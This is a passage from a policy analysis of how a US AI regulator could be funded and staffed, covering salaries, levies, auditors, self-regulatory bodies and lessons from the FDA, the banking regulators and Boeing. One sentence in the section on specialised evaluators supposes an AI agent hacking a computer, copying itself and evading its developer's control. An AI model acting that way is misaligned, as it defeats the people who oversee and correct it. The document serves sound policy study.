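With a ceiling of $400,000, the regulator could match the lower end of what experienced evaluators earn at AI companies, and nothing above it. Critics may ask why the government should pay more if it will lose the best people anyway. But it needs only a few dozen specialists to accept, and the number who would accept depends on how strongly people respond to pay. Economists often write this as:

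people willing at the new salary = people willing at the old salary × (new salary ÷ old salary)^e

The exponent e is the elasticity of supply, which was about 2 in the Mexican experiment. Suppose 20 suitable specialists would work for the GS ceiling of $197,200. If e is 2, about 44 would work for $292,000 and 82 for $400,000. If e is only 0.5, about 24 would work for $292,000 and 28 for $400,000, so raising pay would add few specialists.

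Nobody has measured e for AI specialists, and it probably varies among them. Some have already made so much from company stock that the difference between $200,000 and $400,000 barely matters to them, so the regulator has to attract them with access and influence. Others are finishing doctorates, working at universities or supporting families, and the higher salary could decide whether they join. The British institute's recruits suggest that the second group is fairly large.

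A public employer's work may suffer even when the pay gap is much smaller than the one in AI. Carol Propper and John Van Reenen (2010) studied English hospitals, which paid nurses on a national scale that took little account of local wages. Where other employers paid 10% more, about 7% more patients died after emergency heart attacks, apparently because the hospitals had trouble hiring and keeping permanent nurses. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, and its findings about nurses may not apply to AI researchers.

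Raising salaries is therefore worth trying, even though it won't close the pay gap completely. Paying 100 specialists $400,000 instead of $200,000 would add a modest amount, about $20 million a year before benefits and overheads, and the regulator could stop if it didn't work. To find out whether it worked, the regulator would need to record from the start who turned down offers, who left and why, which the FDA and CISA mostly failed to do. Congress also has to provide the money every year. Otherwise managers will hold back even when they are allowed to pay more, as they did at the FDA's biologics centre.

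## Choosing who pays: annual appropriations, fees or levies

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026. If Congress let it pay specialists $400,000 a year without raising its budget, that money would cover about 29 specialists, including 30% on top of salaries for benefits and overheads, and leave nothing for computing. At the General Schedule pay ceiling, it would cover about 58. An agency might never use the higher pay limit if it had to employ half as many specialists to do so.

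### CAISI's budget

The $15 million figure comes from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, a guide to the bill that Trahan and Jay Obernolte circulated in June 2026. Federal Budget IQ gives a lower figure. The statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law allowed CAISI "up to $10,000,000" of the $55 million for NIST's AI work. The two figures may count different things, and "up to" sets a maximum without guaranteeing any amount. On either figure, CAISI received less than 1% of the $1.847 billion that Congress gave NIST that year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's total.

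The draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above the standard scale. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the authorisation would cover fiscal years 2027 to 2029. On the earlier estimates, 100 specialists at $400,000 each would cost $52 million a year and testing two models a month would cost $24 million, leaving $24 million for lawyers, inspectors and everyone else.

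But an authorisation only permits Congress to vote the money. One set of committees writes the law that creates a programme and sets how much the government may spend on it. The appropriations committees then decide each year how much it gets, which can be far less. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. If CAISI received the same share of its $100 million authorisation, it would get about $58 million.

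CAISI also still lacks the authorization. ArentFox Schiff reported that many observers expected the draft to fail in committee. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), in late June a House panel approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it, but Congress has not passed it.

Congress has still not settled the budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. A stopgap law is funding the government until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The House bill would cut NIST's research account by $119 million, to $725 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That cut is about eight times CAISI's budget. The Senate committee's bill provides $81.1 billion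 for commerce, justice and science together, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is nearly $4 billion more than the House version.

Under a stopgap law, an agency normally spends at the previous year's rate and can't start anything new. If the stopgap runs out, the agency sends most of its staff home, as happened for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. These conditions make it hard to recruit people from AI companies.

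### Fees for drug applications

Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies for reviewing their products. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application that included clinical data. Companies also pay an annual fee of about $440,000 for most approved prescription drugs. These fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

In return, the FDA agreed to review deadlines and used the money to hire reviewers. GAO found that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug, so a single rejection doesn't reduce the agency's fee revenue.

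A regulator funded entirely by such fees would still have a reason to encourage applications. Suppose it needs $100 million a year and AI developers submit 72 models, so it charges about $1.4 million a model. If a strict new test led developers to submit only 48, the regulator would lose a third of its income just as each review became more demanding. Developers might also bundle several changes into one release to save on fees. Congress has reduced this problem at the FDA by having application fees supply only a fifth of drug-fee revenue and annual fees the rest.

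### Charging nuclear licensees for nearly everything

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, apart from a few activities that Congress excludes. In fiscal 2024 it recovered roughly 85% of its $944 million budget. It bills companies by the hour, at $317 that year, for work on their own applications and inspections. It covers most other costs with annual fees, which came to more than $5 million for each working reactor.

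Hourly billing would have some appeal for AI, because a developer that submitted a confused safety report, rather than its more careful rivals, would pay for the extra weeks officials spent on it. But hourly billing also discourages companies from asking for advice early, when problems are cheapest to fix. Start-ups designing new kinds of nuclear reactor complained about the cost for years, and in 2024 Congress cut the hourly rate they are charged by more than half.

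Annual fees have a different weakness when few companies pay them. When a reactor closes, the NRC's fixed costs fall on the remaining reactors, and Congress has capped the reactor fee to limit this. An AI regulator would start with perhaps five or six payers, so a merger between two of them could noticeably raise the other companies' fees.

Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend, even though the industry's fees repay the Treasury. The Patent and Trademark Office has a similar arrangement. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* provides it with $5.16 billion, which fees fully offset. Before a reform in 2011, Congress repeatedly limited the office to spending less than it collected in fees and used the difference for other things. Inventors were in effect paying a tax, and they waited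 longer for their patents.

### Levies on banks in proportion to size

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) collects its own money and spends it without an annual vote by Congress. Twice a year it charges each national bank an assessment based on the bank's assets, and these assessments supply nearly all of its roughly $1.2 billion annual income. Larger banks pay more in total but less for each extra dollar of assets, because supervising a bank twice as large doesn't take twice the work.

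A bank pays the OCC whether or not it has asked for anything, which makes the income steady. The OCC also charges troubled banks more, adding half to the assessment of a bank with a mediocre supervisory rating and doubling it for a bank with a poor one. An AI regulator could add a similar surcharge for a developer with repeated security failures, because that developer would take up more staff time. The surcharge would have to be small, though, or officials would have a financial reason to find fault.

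### The CFPB and money from the Federal Reserve

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gets its funding from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its director requests what the bureau needs, up to a ceiling set by statute. In fiscal 2024 the ceiling was about $785 million, or 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

A trade group for payday lenders argued that the permanent funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was unconstitutional, since the Constitution allows government spending only under "Appropriations made by Law". In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from an identified source for stated purposes. It doesn't have to expire after a year.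 Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that the bureau could now pay for its own agenda without Congress's control. After this ruling, Congress could clearly give an AI regulator permanent funding.

That protection looks less valuable now than it did in 2024. In February 2025 the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July Congress cut the ceiling from 12% to 6.5%. In November the Justice Department concluded that the bureau couldn't lawfully draw any money while the Fed was making losses, though a federal judge rejected that reading at the end of December. The CFPB's founders had protected its funding from a hostile appropriations committee, but a director who didn't want the money could stop it much faster. After *Slaughter*, any president could appoint such a director to an AI regulator.

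### New York's levy on AI developers

New York has adopted the first levy of this kind for frontier AI. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. The department must divide all of the office's running costs, direct and indirect, among "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. A company that hasn't paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

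That ban matters more than the fines. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement. That comes to $365,000 a year, which might well be less than the levy. The office can also order a company to pay what it owes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first breach of the main safety duties and up to $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

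The act requires companies to pay "pro rata" but doesn't specify the basis for calculating their shares. The department could divide the costs equally, or in proportion to revenue or computing power. The act also sets no limit on the total, so companies may eventually argue about how many staff the office needs.

The weakness of the 10^26 threshold also affects who pays. A company that has ever trained a model above it stays on the list, even if it later switches to more efficient methods. A newcomer that used those methods from the start might never be listed, however capable its models were. The older companies would then pay for an office that oversees the whole field.

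Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. DIGIT, New York's AI oversight office, has begun work on a small scale. On 21 September, Hochul announced the appointment of its first full-time employee, technology lawyer Marc Gilman, as deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

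Much of the technical work may go to a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety plans. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). That is more than three times CAISI's annual budget, but capital funding usually pays for buildings and equipment, so the centre can't rely on it for salaries.

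New York's levy could also disappear before it has raised much. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Great American AI Act would replace the RAISE Act with a federal version.

### Dividing $100 million among five developers

Whether a levy is fair depends mostly on how the government divides it. The table splits a $100 million levy among five developers, first equally and then in proportion to revenue in 2025, the last complete year. Alphabet and Meta publish their revenue. The other three figures are rough press estimates, and xAI's covers all of SpaceX.

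| Developer | Revenue in 2025 | Equal share | Equal share as % of revenue | Share by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $403 billion | $20 million | 0.005% | $63.2 million |
| Meta | $201 billion | $20 million | 0.010% | $31.5 million |
| xAI (SpaceX) | $16 billion | $20 million | 0.13% | $2.5 million |
| OpenAI | $13 billion | $20 million | 0.15% | $2.0 million |
| Anthropic | $5 billion | $20 million | 0.40% | $0.8 million |

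If the government divides the levy in proportion to revenue, each company pays about 0.016% of its sales. All five could easily afford any of these amounts, and the percentages for OpenAI and Anthropic would already be lower because their sales have grown quickly since 2025. The choice matters much more to a newcomer. A sixth developer with revenue of just over $500 million would pay $16.7 million, or about 3.3% of its sales, under equal shares, but about $78,000 under a revenue-based levy.

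Revenue is a poor measure of how much work each company creates for the regulator, however. Google and Meta would pay 95% of the levy, largely because they sell advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models would take up a lot of the testers' time, would pay less than 3% between them. Counting only revenue from AI would be fairer in principle, but Google could argue for years about how much of its search income comes from AI. Spending on computing power for training would match the regulator's work more closely, and the regulator would probably need that figure anyway. A simple compromise is to divide half the levy equally, at least among companies above a certain size, and the other half in proportion to revenue. Google would then pay about $42 million and Anthropic about $10 million.

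### Whether fees make regulators lenient

Many people instinctively object to fees because they think a regulator won't be strict with the companies that pay for it. The economists Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela tested this on American banks in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. Banks that pay higher fees are also larger, and large banks differ from small ones in many ways, so simply comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of fees. Kisin and Manela instead used the kinks in the fee schedule, the sizes at which the charge for each extra dollar of assets suddenly drops. Banks just above and just below a kink should otherwise be much alike, so if the relationship between size and risk-taking also changes there, the fee is the likely reason.

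One study of bank supervision found that supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid higher fees, and that these banks took more risk. The result assumes that nothing else changes at the bank sizes where fees change, which is plausible but hard to prove. It is still better evidence than the usual anecdotes about industry-funded regulators.

Relying on fees is a bigger problem when firms can change regulators, as American banks can. A bank can swap its national charter for a state one and then pay its fees to a different regulator. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, the largest institution under the thrift office, supplied 12% to 15% of the office's income. A Senate investigation found that the office had identified serious problems at Washington Mutual for years and done little about them. Washington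 Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office.

A frontier developer would have only one federal regulator, so it couldn't shop around in this way. But the regulator would depend on each payer much more than the thrift office depended on Washington Mutual. Each developer would supply 20% of the budget if they paid equal shares, and Google alone would supply 63% if the levy were based on revenue. This dependence is tolerable if Google owes the money whatever the regulator decides, but it would be dangerous for the regulator to have to negotiate next year's amount with Google.

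The law that allows the FDA to charge drug fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, mainly on how fast the FDA will review drugs. The current law expires in September 2027. Congress can reject the deal, but thousands of FDA jobs depend on it.

The resulting deadlines seem to affect the FDA's judgement. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. Those drugs were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need a severe warning on the label. The FDA disputed the data, and the journal published corrections, but the main pattern remained. Carpenter and other colleagues found it again in a larger 2012 study.

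The deadlines may still have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn was 56,000 years. The balance may be similar for most AI models. These figures are less reassuring for the few models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can recall an open-weight model the way the FDA can withdraw a bad drug after a few hundred injuries.

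The deadline studies are also better evidence about the effects of hurrying reviews than about the effects of who pays for them. If Congress funded the FDA entirely from taxes and kept the deadlines, the reviewers would presumably still rush. An AI statute could therefore charge developers for the regulator's costs without promising them a decision by a certain date.

### Starving a regulator through its budget

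Annual appropriations remove the regulator's dependence on the companies but leave it dependent on politicians whom the companies can lobby. Leading the Future, a political group funded largely by AI investors and executives, raised about $125 million in 2025, more than eight times CAISI's budget for the next year. Opponents of regulation can weaken the regulator by persuading a few members of an appropriations subcommittee to keep its budget flat. They don't need to win a vote to repeal the statute, which voters might notice.

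Budget cuts can greatly reduce an agency's enforcement without any change in the law. The Congressional Budget Office found in 2020 that the Internal Revenue Service's appropriations had fallen by about 20% after inflation between 2010 and 2018. The agency lost more than a fifth of its staff, and the share of individual tax returns it examined fell by nearly half. Its audits bring in more tax than they cost, so the cuts didn't save money. An AI regulator would find it harder to defend its budget, because its successes would mostly be harms that didn't happen.

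Congress can also use the budget to block a particular rule. For years its spending laws have barred the SEC from finalizing a rule that would require companies to disclose their political donations. A similar clause could stop an AI regulator from lowering its threshold for covered models without affecting its other work.

But yearly votes can also protect an agency from the president. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration asked for a $325 million cut to NIST, and a House panel proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. The annual vote is also one of the few controls Congress has left after *Slaughter*, since Congress can use it to attach conditions to the money, such as a duty to publish test results. Congress has much less bargaining power over a regulator that is run by a president's appointees and funded automatically.

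On balance, a compulsory levy looks safer than voluntary fees or an ordinary appropriation, provided Congress sets both the total and the formula in the statute. Companies then can't negotiate their payments with the regulator, and legislators have to pass a law to cut its budget. Congress could keep some control by requiring the regulator to publish its accounts and letting GAO audit them.

Levies have a good legal precedent in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a levy on pipeline companies that paid for federal safety work. Congress had told the Transportation Department to base the charges on pipeline length, volume carried, revenue or a mix of them, and had tied the total to the programme's appropriation. The statute has to authorise the levy explicitly, because the general federal law on fees lets an agency charge a company only for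 a specific benefit to that company, and an investigation is hard to describe as a benefit to the developer under investigation.

Even a well-drafted levy can't pay for the regulator's first year, because staff must work out who owes what before they can collect it, and companies may challenge the bills in court. Congress would need to appropriate perhaps a year or two of running costs, in funds that don't expire each September, so that the regulator could hire its first specialists before any levy payments came in.

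## Using expertise from outside the permanent staff

Even a regulator with steady funding couldn't employ every specialist it might need. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid might require 50 experts for three weeks, and no agency would keep that many on its payroll in case of one. The regulator can borrow people, keep outside experts on call, or leave some of the work to private auditors or the developers' own engineers. These arrangements save money and bring in recent knowledge, but the regulator relies on the judgement of people who work for someone else.

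### Borrowing people

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres. An assignment can last two years, and the agency and the home institution can extend it once for up to two more. They can split the salary however they like, so a professor can keep a university salary above the General Schedule ceiling while working for the government. Borrowed staff can lead projects but can't supervise federal employees.

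This would suit academics and staff of non-profit evaluators such as METR. But the act excludes for-profit companies, where most people with frontier experience work. Setting up an assignment usually takes three to six months. Either side can end it at any time, so a university might recall its expert during an emergency.

Another statute lets an agency hire people from companies as temporary experts or consultants. Their pay can't exceed the base rate for the top General Schedule grade, about $163,000 in 2025, but those who waive government pay can keep their company salary. Regulations forbid agencies to use them to do regular employees' work or cover staff shortages, so a regulator could ask a consultant to help design a new kind of test but not to clear a backlog of ordinary ones. For a "critical hiring need", an agency can also hire someone for 30 days at ordinary federal pay and extend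 the appointment once.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* looked at whether the government could use such methods to bring in experts during an AI-related crisis. It concluded that they could work in principle, but that long hiring times, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules make them too slow for a crisis, when the government would need people within days or weeks.

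### A reserve and standby contracts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends a National AI Reserve Corps to deal with these delays. The government would recruit and clear experts in advance, and they would keep their ordinary jobs until it called them. They would train with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year, so that they would know who was in charge before an emergency began. Reservists would count as "special government employees", who can serve up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. The Army did something similar in June 2025, when it made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels.

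A reserve can't replace permanent staff. If 50 reservists each serve 20 days a year, they provide 1,000 working days, about as many as four or five full-time employees. That would be a great help in a single emergency, but it wouldn't be enough to test many models over a year.

The people who know most about a model that has caused an accident work for the company that built it. The regulator needs their help, but it shouldn't let them decide what went wrong. If it brings in a rival's engineers instead, they may see trade secrets and then go back to their employer. A reserve of outside experts should therefore draw on several companies and on universities, and its managers should decide in advance who has to stay out of which cases.

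Standby contracts work much the same way, except that the experts stay on a contractor's payroll. The government clears them beforehand and pays only for the hours they work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already arranges goods and services this way before disasters. Signing the contracts in advance avoids delay, since a new contract often takes months to negotiate.

Most conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees don't apply in the same way to a contractor's staff, which makes contracts quicker to use but riskier. Contractors also can't make decisions that belong to the government, such as whether to suspend a model, and the agency needs its own experts to supervise them. Congress should probably fund both a reserve and standby contracts, since they cost little when not in use, but the permanent staff must still include someone who knows whom to call and what to ask.

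### From regulatory markets to licensed auditors

Private organisations could also do much of the everyday regulation. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that the government set the results it wants, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch later. A regulator that failed to achieve the results would lose its licence.

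*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), a longer version of the argument, presents the proposal as an answer to two problems. Legislators and officials have trouble turning broad goals into technical rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have the technical skill, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. Under the proposal, elected governments would make the political choices and private regulators would compete to find the best methods. For example, a bank's private regulator might build software that automatically samples transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems handled them. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would develop such tools itself. Clark's company, Anthropic, would be one of those regulated.

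American bills provide for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to audit AI developers. Fathom, a non-profit that has written model legislation for IVOs, argues on *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* that competition between certifiers could start a "race to the top" in safety standards.

According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has gone furthest. Its consumer protection department can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot scheme, and their certificates will help companies in court but not fully shield them. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have protected certified developers from lawsuits over harm. Virginia is studying the idea, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

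It isn't clear who would run private regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) asks whether people would leave AI developers to start them, and whether the developers would then buy them out. In the paper's model, if the government pays private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, AI companies learn to behave just well enough to match the regulators' current effort, and the regulators have little reason to improve. The model gives better results when the government pays them regularly and withholds the money if they miss something they should have found.

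### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so competition may favour the auditors that scrutinise developers least.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $5 million a year from a developer that would otherwise stay for another five years. If the auditor reports a serious flaw, there is a 50% chance that the developer will leave, so reporting costs the auditor $12.5 million on average. If the auditor hides the flaw and the government finds out, the auditor loses a licence worth $60 million. With a 10% chance of detection, hiding the flaw costs only $6 million on average, so an auditor that cares only about money will hide it. Such an auditor will report the flaw only if the chance of detection is above about 21%. If the government assigns the auditors, the developer can't leave and the auditor has much less to gain from hiding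 the flaw.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this reasoning. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. Those plants got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other people repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

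Because the researchers made all these changes together, they can't say how much each one mattered. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. But their results are much better evidence than a general belief that auditors will protect their reputations, and they suggest a fairly easy improvement to the IVO bills.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main check on the auditor |
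|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Loss of licence |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | The developer, if it wants legal protection | The developer | Accreditation by the attorney general |
| Connecticut's pilot | The developer, if it wants help in court | The developer | Approval by the state |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | None in law |
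| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Repeated measurements |

The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of IVOs. An insurer that wrongly judges a developer to be safe has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to assess developers carefully. This probably works for moderate accidents but is less convincing for the worst ones, because an insurer can't lose more than its policy limit or its own capital, and a biological attack could cost far more than either. American nuclear plants carry about $500 million of private insurance per site, with an industry pool and a legal limit on liability beyond that, and they still have a government regulator.

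### The auditors due by 31 December

The six companies in the White House accord have chosen the version with the fewest controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists several deadlines besides the one for hiring an external auditor. The companies also have until 31 December to form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a plan for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

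The companies have to hire auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will presumably check. Good auditors could use that time to point out weak standards, but a company could also choose an auditor whose view of the standards it already likes.

In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assurance sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm would gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair. Financial auditors answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work, and use accounting rules that took decades to develop. AI auditors have neither. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

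President Trump's practical reason for relying on the companies was that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). That is true, but it applies to a private auditor as much as to an official. Still, even a limited audit might help outsiders tell companies with excellent safety practices from mediocre ones, if the company publishes it. Fortune (2026) pointed out in August that outsiders had no independent way to do this.

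### A self-regulatory body

Several leading developers want a more permanent arrangement. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were by September discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

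FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises it and must approve most of its rules. A similar body for AI could pay market salaries, collect fees from its members and update its tests without going through federal rulemaking. An agency would oversee it and decide the most serious cases.

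The nuclear industry offers a fairly encouraging example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers to inspect its members' plants and grades the results. The companies take the inspections seriously partly because a bad accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

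The securities industry's history is less encouraging. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, starts with the 1934 law that left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a "shotgun" behind the door and hope never to use it. The exchanges performed less well than Congress had hoped, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and disciplinary decisions. Private regulators kept doing the daily work, but under increasingly close federal control.

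Frazier thinks the same would happen to an AI body, for constitutional as well as practical reasons. Congress can't let a private organisation use government power without real public supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. If an AI body could keep a model off the market, courts would probably require similar protection for the developer. Each review and appeal would then reduce the speed that made self-regulation attractive.

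The brokers' own regulator has also missed misconduct by its most important members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted certain prices for many popular shares, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to police the dealers properly. An AI body would have five or six large members instead of thousands, so each would have more influence over it. Competitors who meet to set testing rules may also be tempted to collude on other matters.

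Frazier proposes that Congress create several specialised private evaluators, each overseen by an agency that knows its subject. An evaluator for hacking might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set the thresholds and the minimum standard for tests. Only government could impose penalties or block a release, which seems right. Splitting the evaluators by subject is more doubtful, because an AI agent can break into a computer, copy itself and evade its developer's control in a single incident, and no existing agency specialises in AI that evades its developer's control.

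### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The FAA goes further than hiring outside auditors by letting manufacturers' own employees decide, on its behalf, whether much of an aircraft's design meets safety rules. In 2019 its acting head told senators that doing all of this work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

Since 2009, Boeing has had a unit of engineers who are its own employees but act for the FAA when they approve part of a design. The FAA used to appoint such engineers one by one and have them report to it directly, but under the new system Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers. The unit had about 1,500 people during the 737 MAX project, while the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45.

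The FAA decided which of Boeing's certification plans for the MAX to check itself. It kept many at first but delegated more as the project went on. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

One of the new features was software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down in some conditions. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. The inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS in the two crashes that killed 346 people and led to the aircraft's grounding.

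A House committee found in 2020 that people inside Boeing had seen warning signs. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, while designers were assuming about four seconds. Some of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew about the result, and the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the engineers in the unit said they had experienced undue pressure.

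More expertise at the FAA might not have prevented the second 737 MAX crash, because the agency already had a good estimate of the danger. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

Congress kept the delegation system but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now must approve the individual engineers in units like Boeing's and give them advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with the engineers' work for the FAA can face penalties. The agency also must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical new features.

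An expert panel required by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit was better protected but managers could still retaliate against its engineers. A fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight the month before because Boeing workers had left out four bolts. The FAA nevertheless renewed the unit's authority for three years in May 2025. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some individual aircraft, with the company and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks.

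Most aircraft the FAA certified this way have been very safe, so the MAX doesn't prove that delegation always fails. But the agency had decided how closely to check the software before Boeing made it much more powerful. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, because a developer might retrain a model or give it new tools after officials have agreed to rely on the company's tests. The statute should make developers report such changes, and it should let the regulator take back any test it has delegated.

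### Officials who move to industry

Outside firms can also influence a regulator's employees who hope to work for them later. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient with other firms that might have hired them. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, since later inventors cited them less.

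Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) found a different pattern among 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts. Lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher, for example by recovering more money or naming the chief executive as a defendant. But those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC seemed to have been softer, as did those based in Washington.

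The prospect of a private-sector job can make an official stricter or more lenient, because employers want different things. A law firm may hire someone who has won difficult cases, so an ambitious official has a reason to be strict and to learn the subject well. A company that wants approvals may prefer someone who has been friendly. The effect also depends on how easily others can see the official's work. A lawyer's wins and losses are public, but few people notice when a patent examiner is a little too generous.

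Model testers are in some ways more like the patent examiners. They make technical judgements in private, and only a few companies are likely to hire them at several times their salary. But developers also want to hire people who can find flaws in their models, which gives testers a reason to be thorough. Publishing test results would strengthen that incentive by letting testers build a reputation for thoroughness.

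Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific case they handled. It doesn't generally stop a tester from joining a developer the next day and advising it behind the scenes. Bank regulation is stricter and requires a bank's senior examiner to wait a year before working for that bank.

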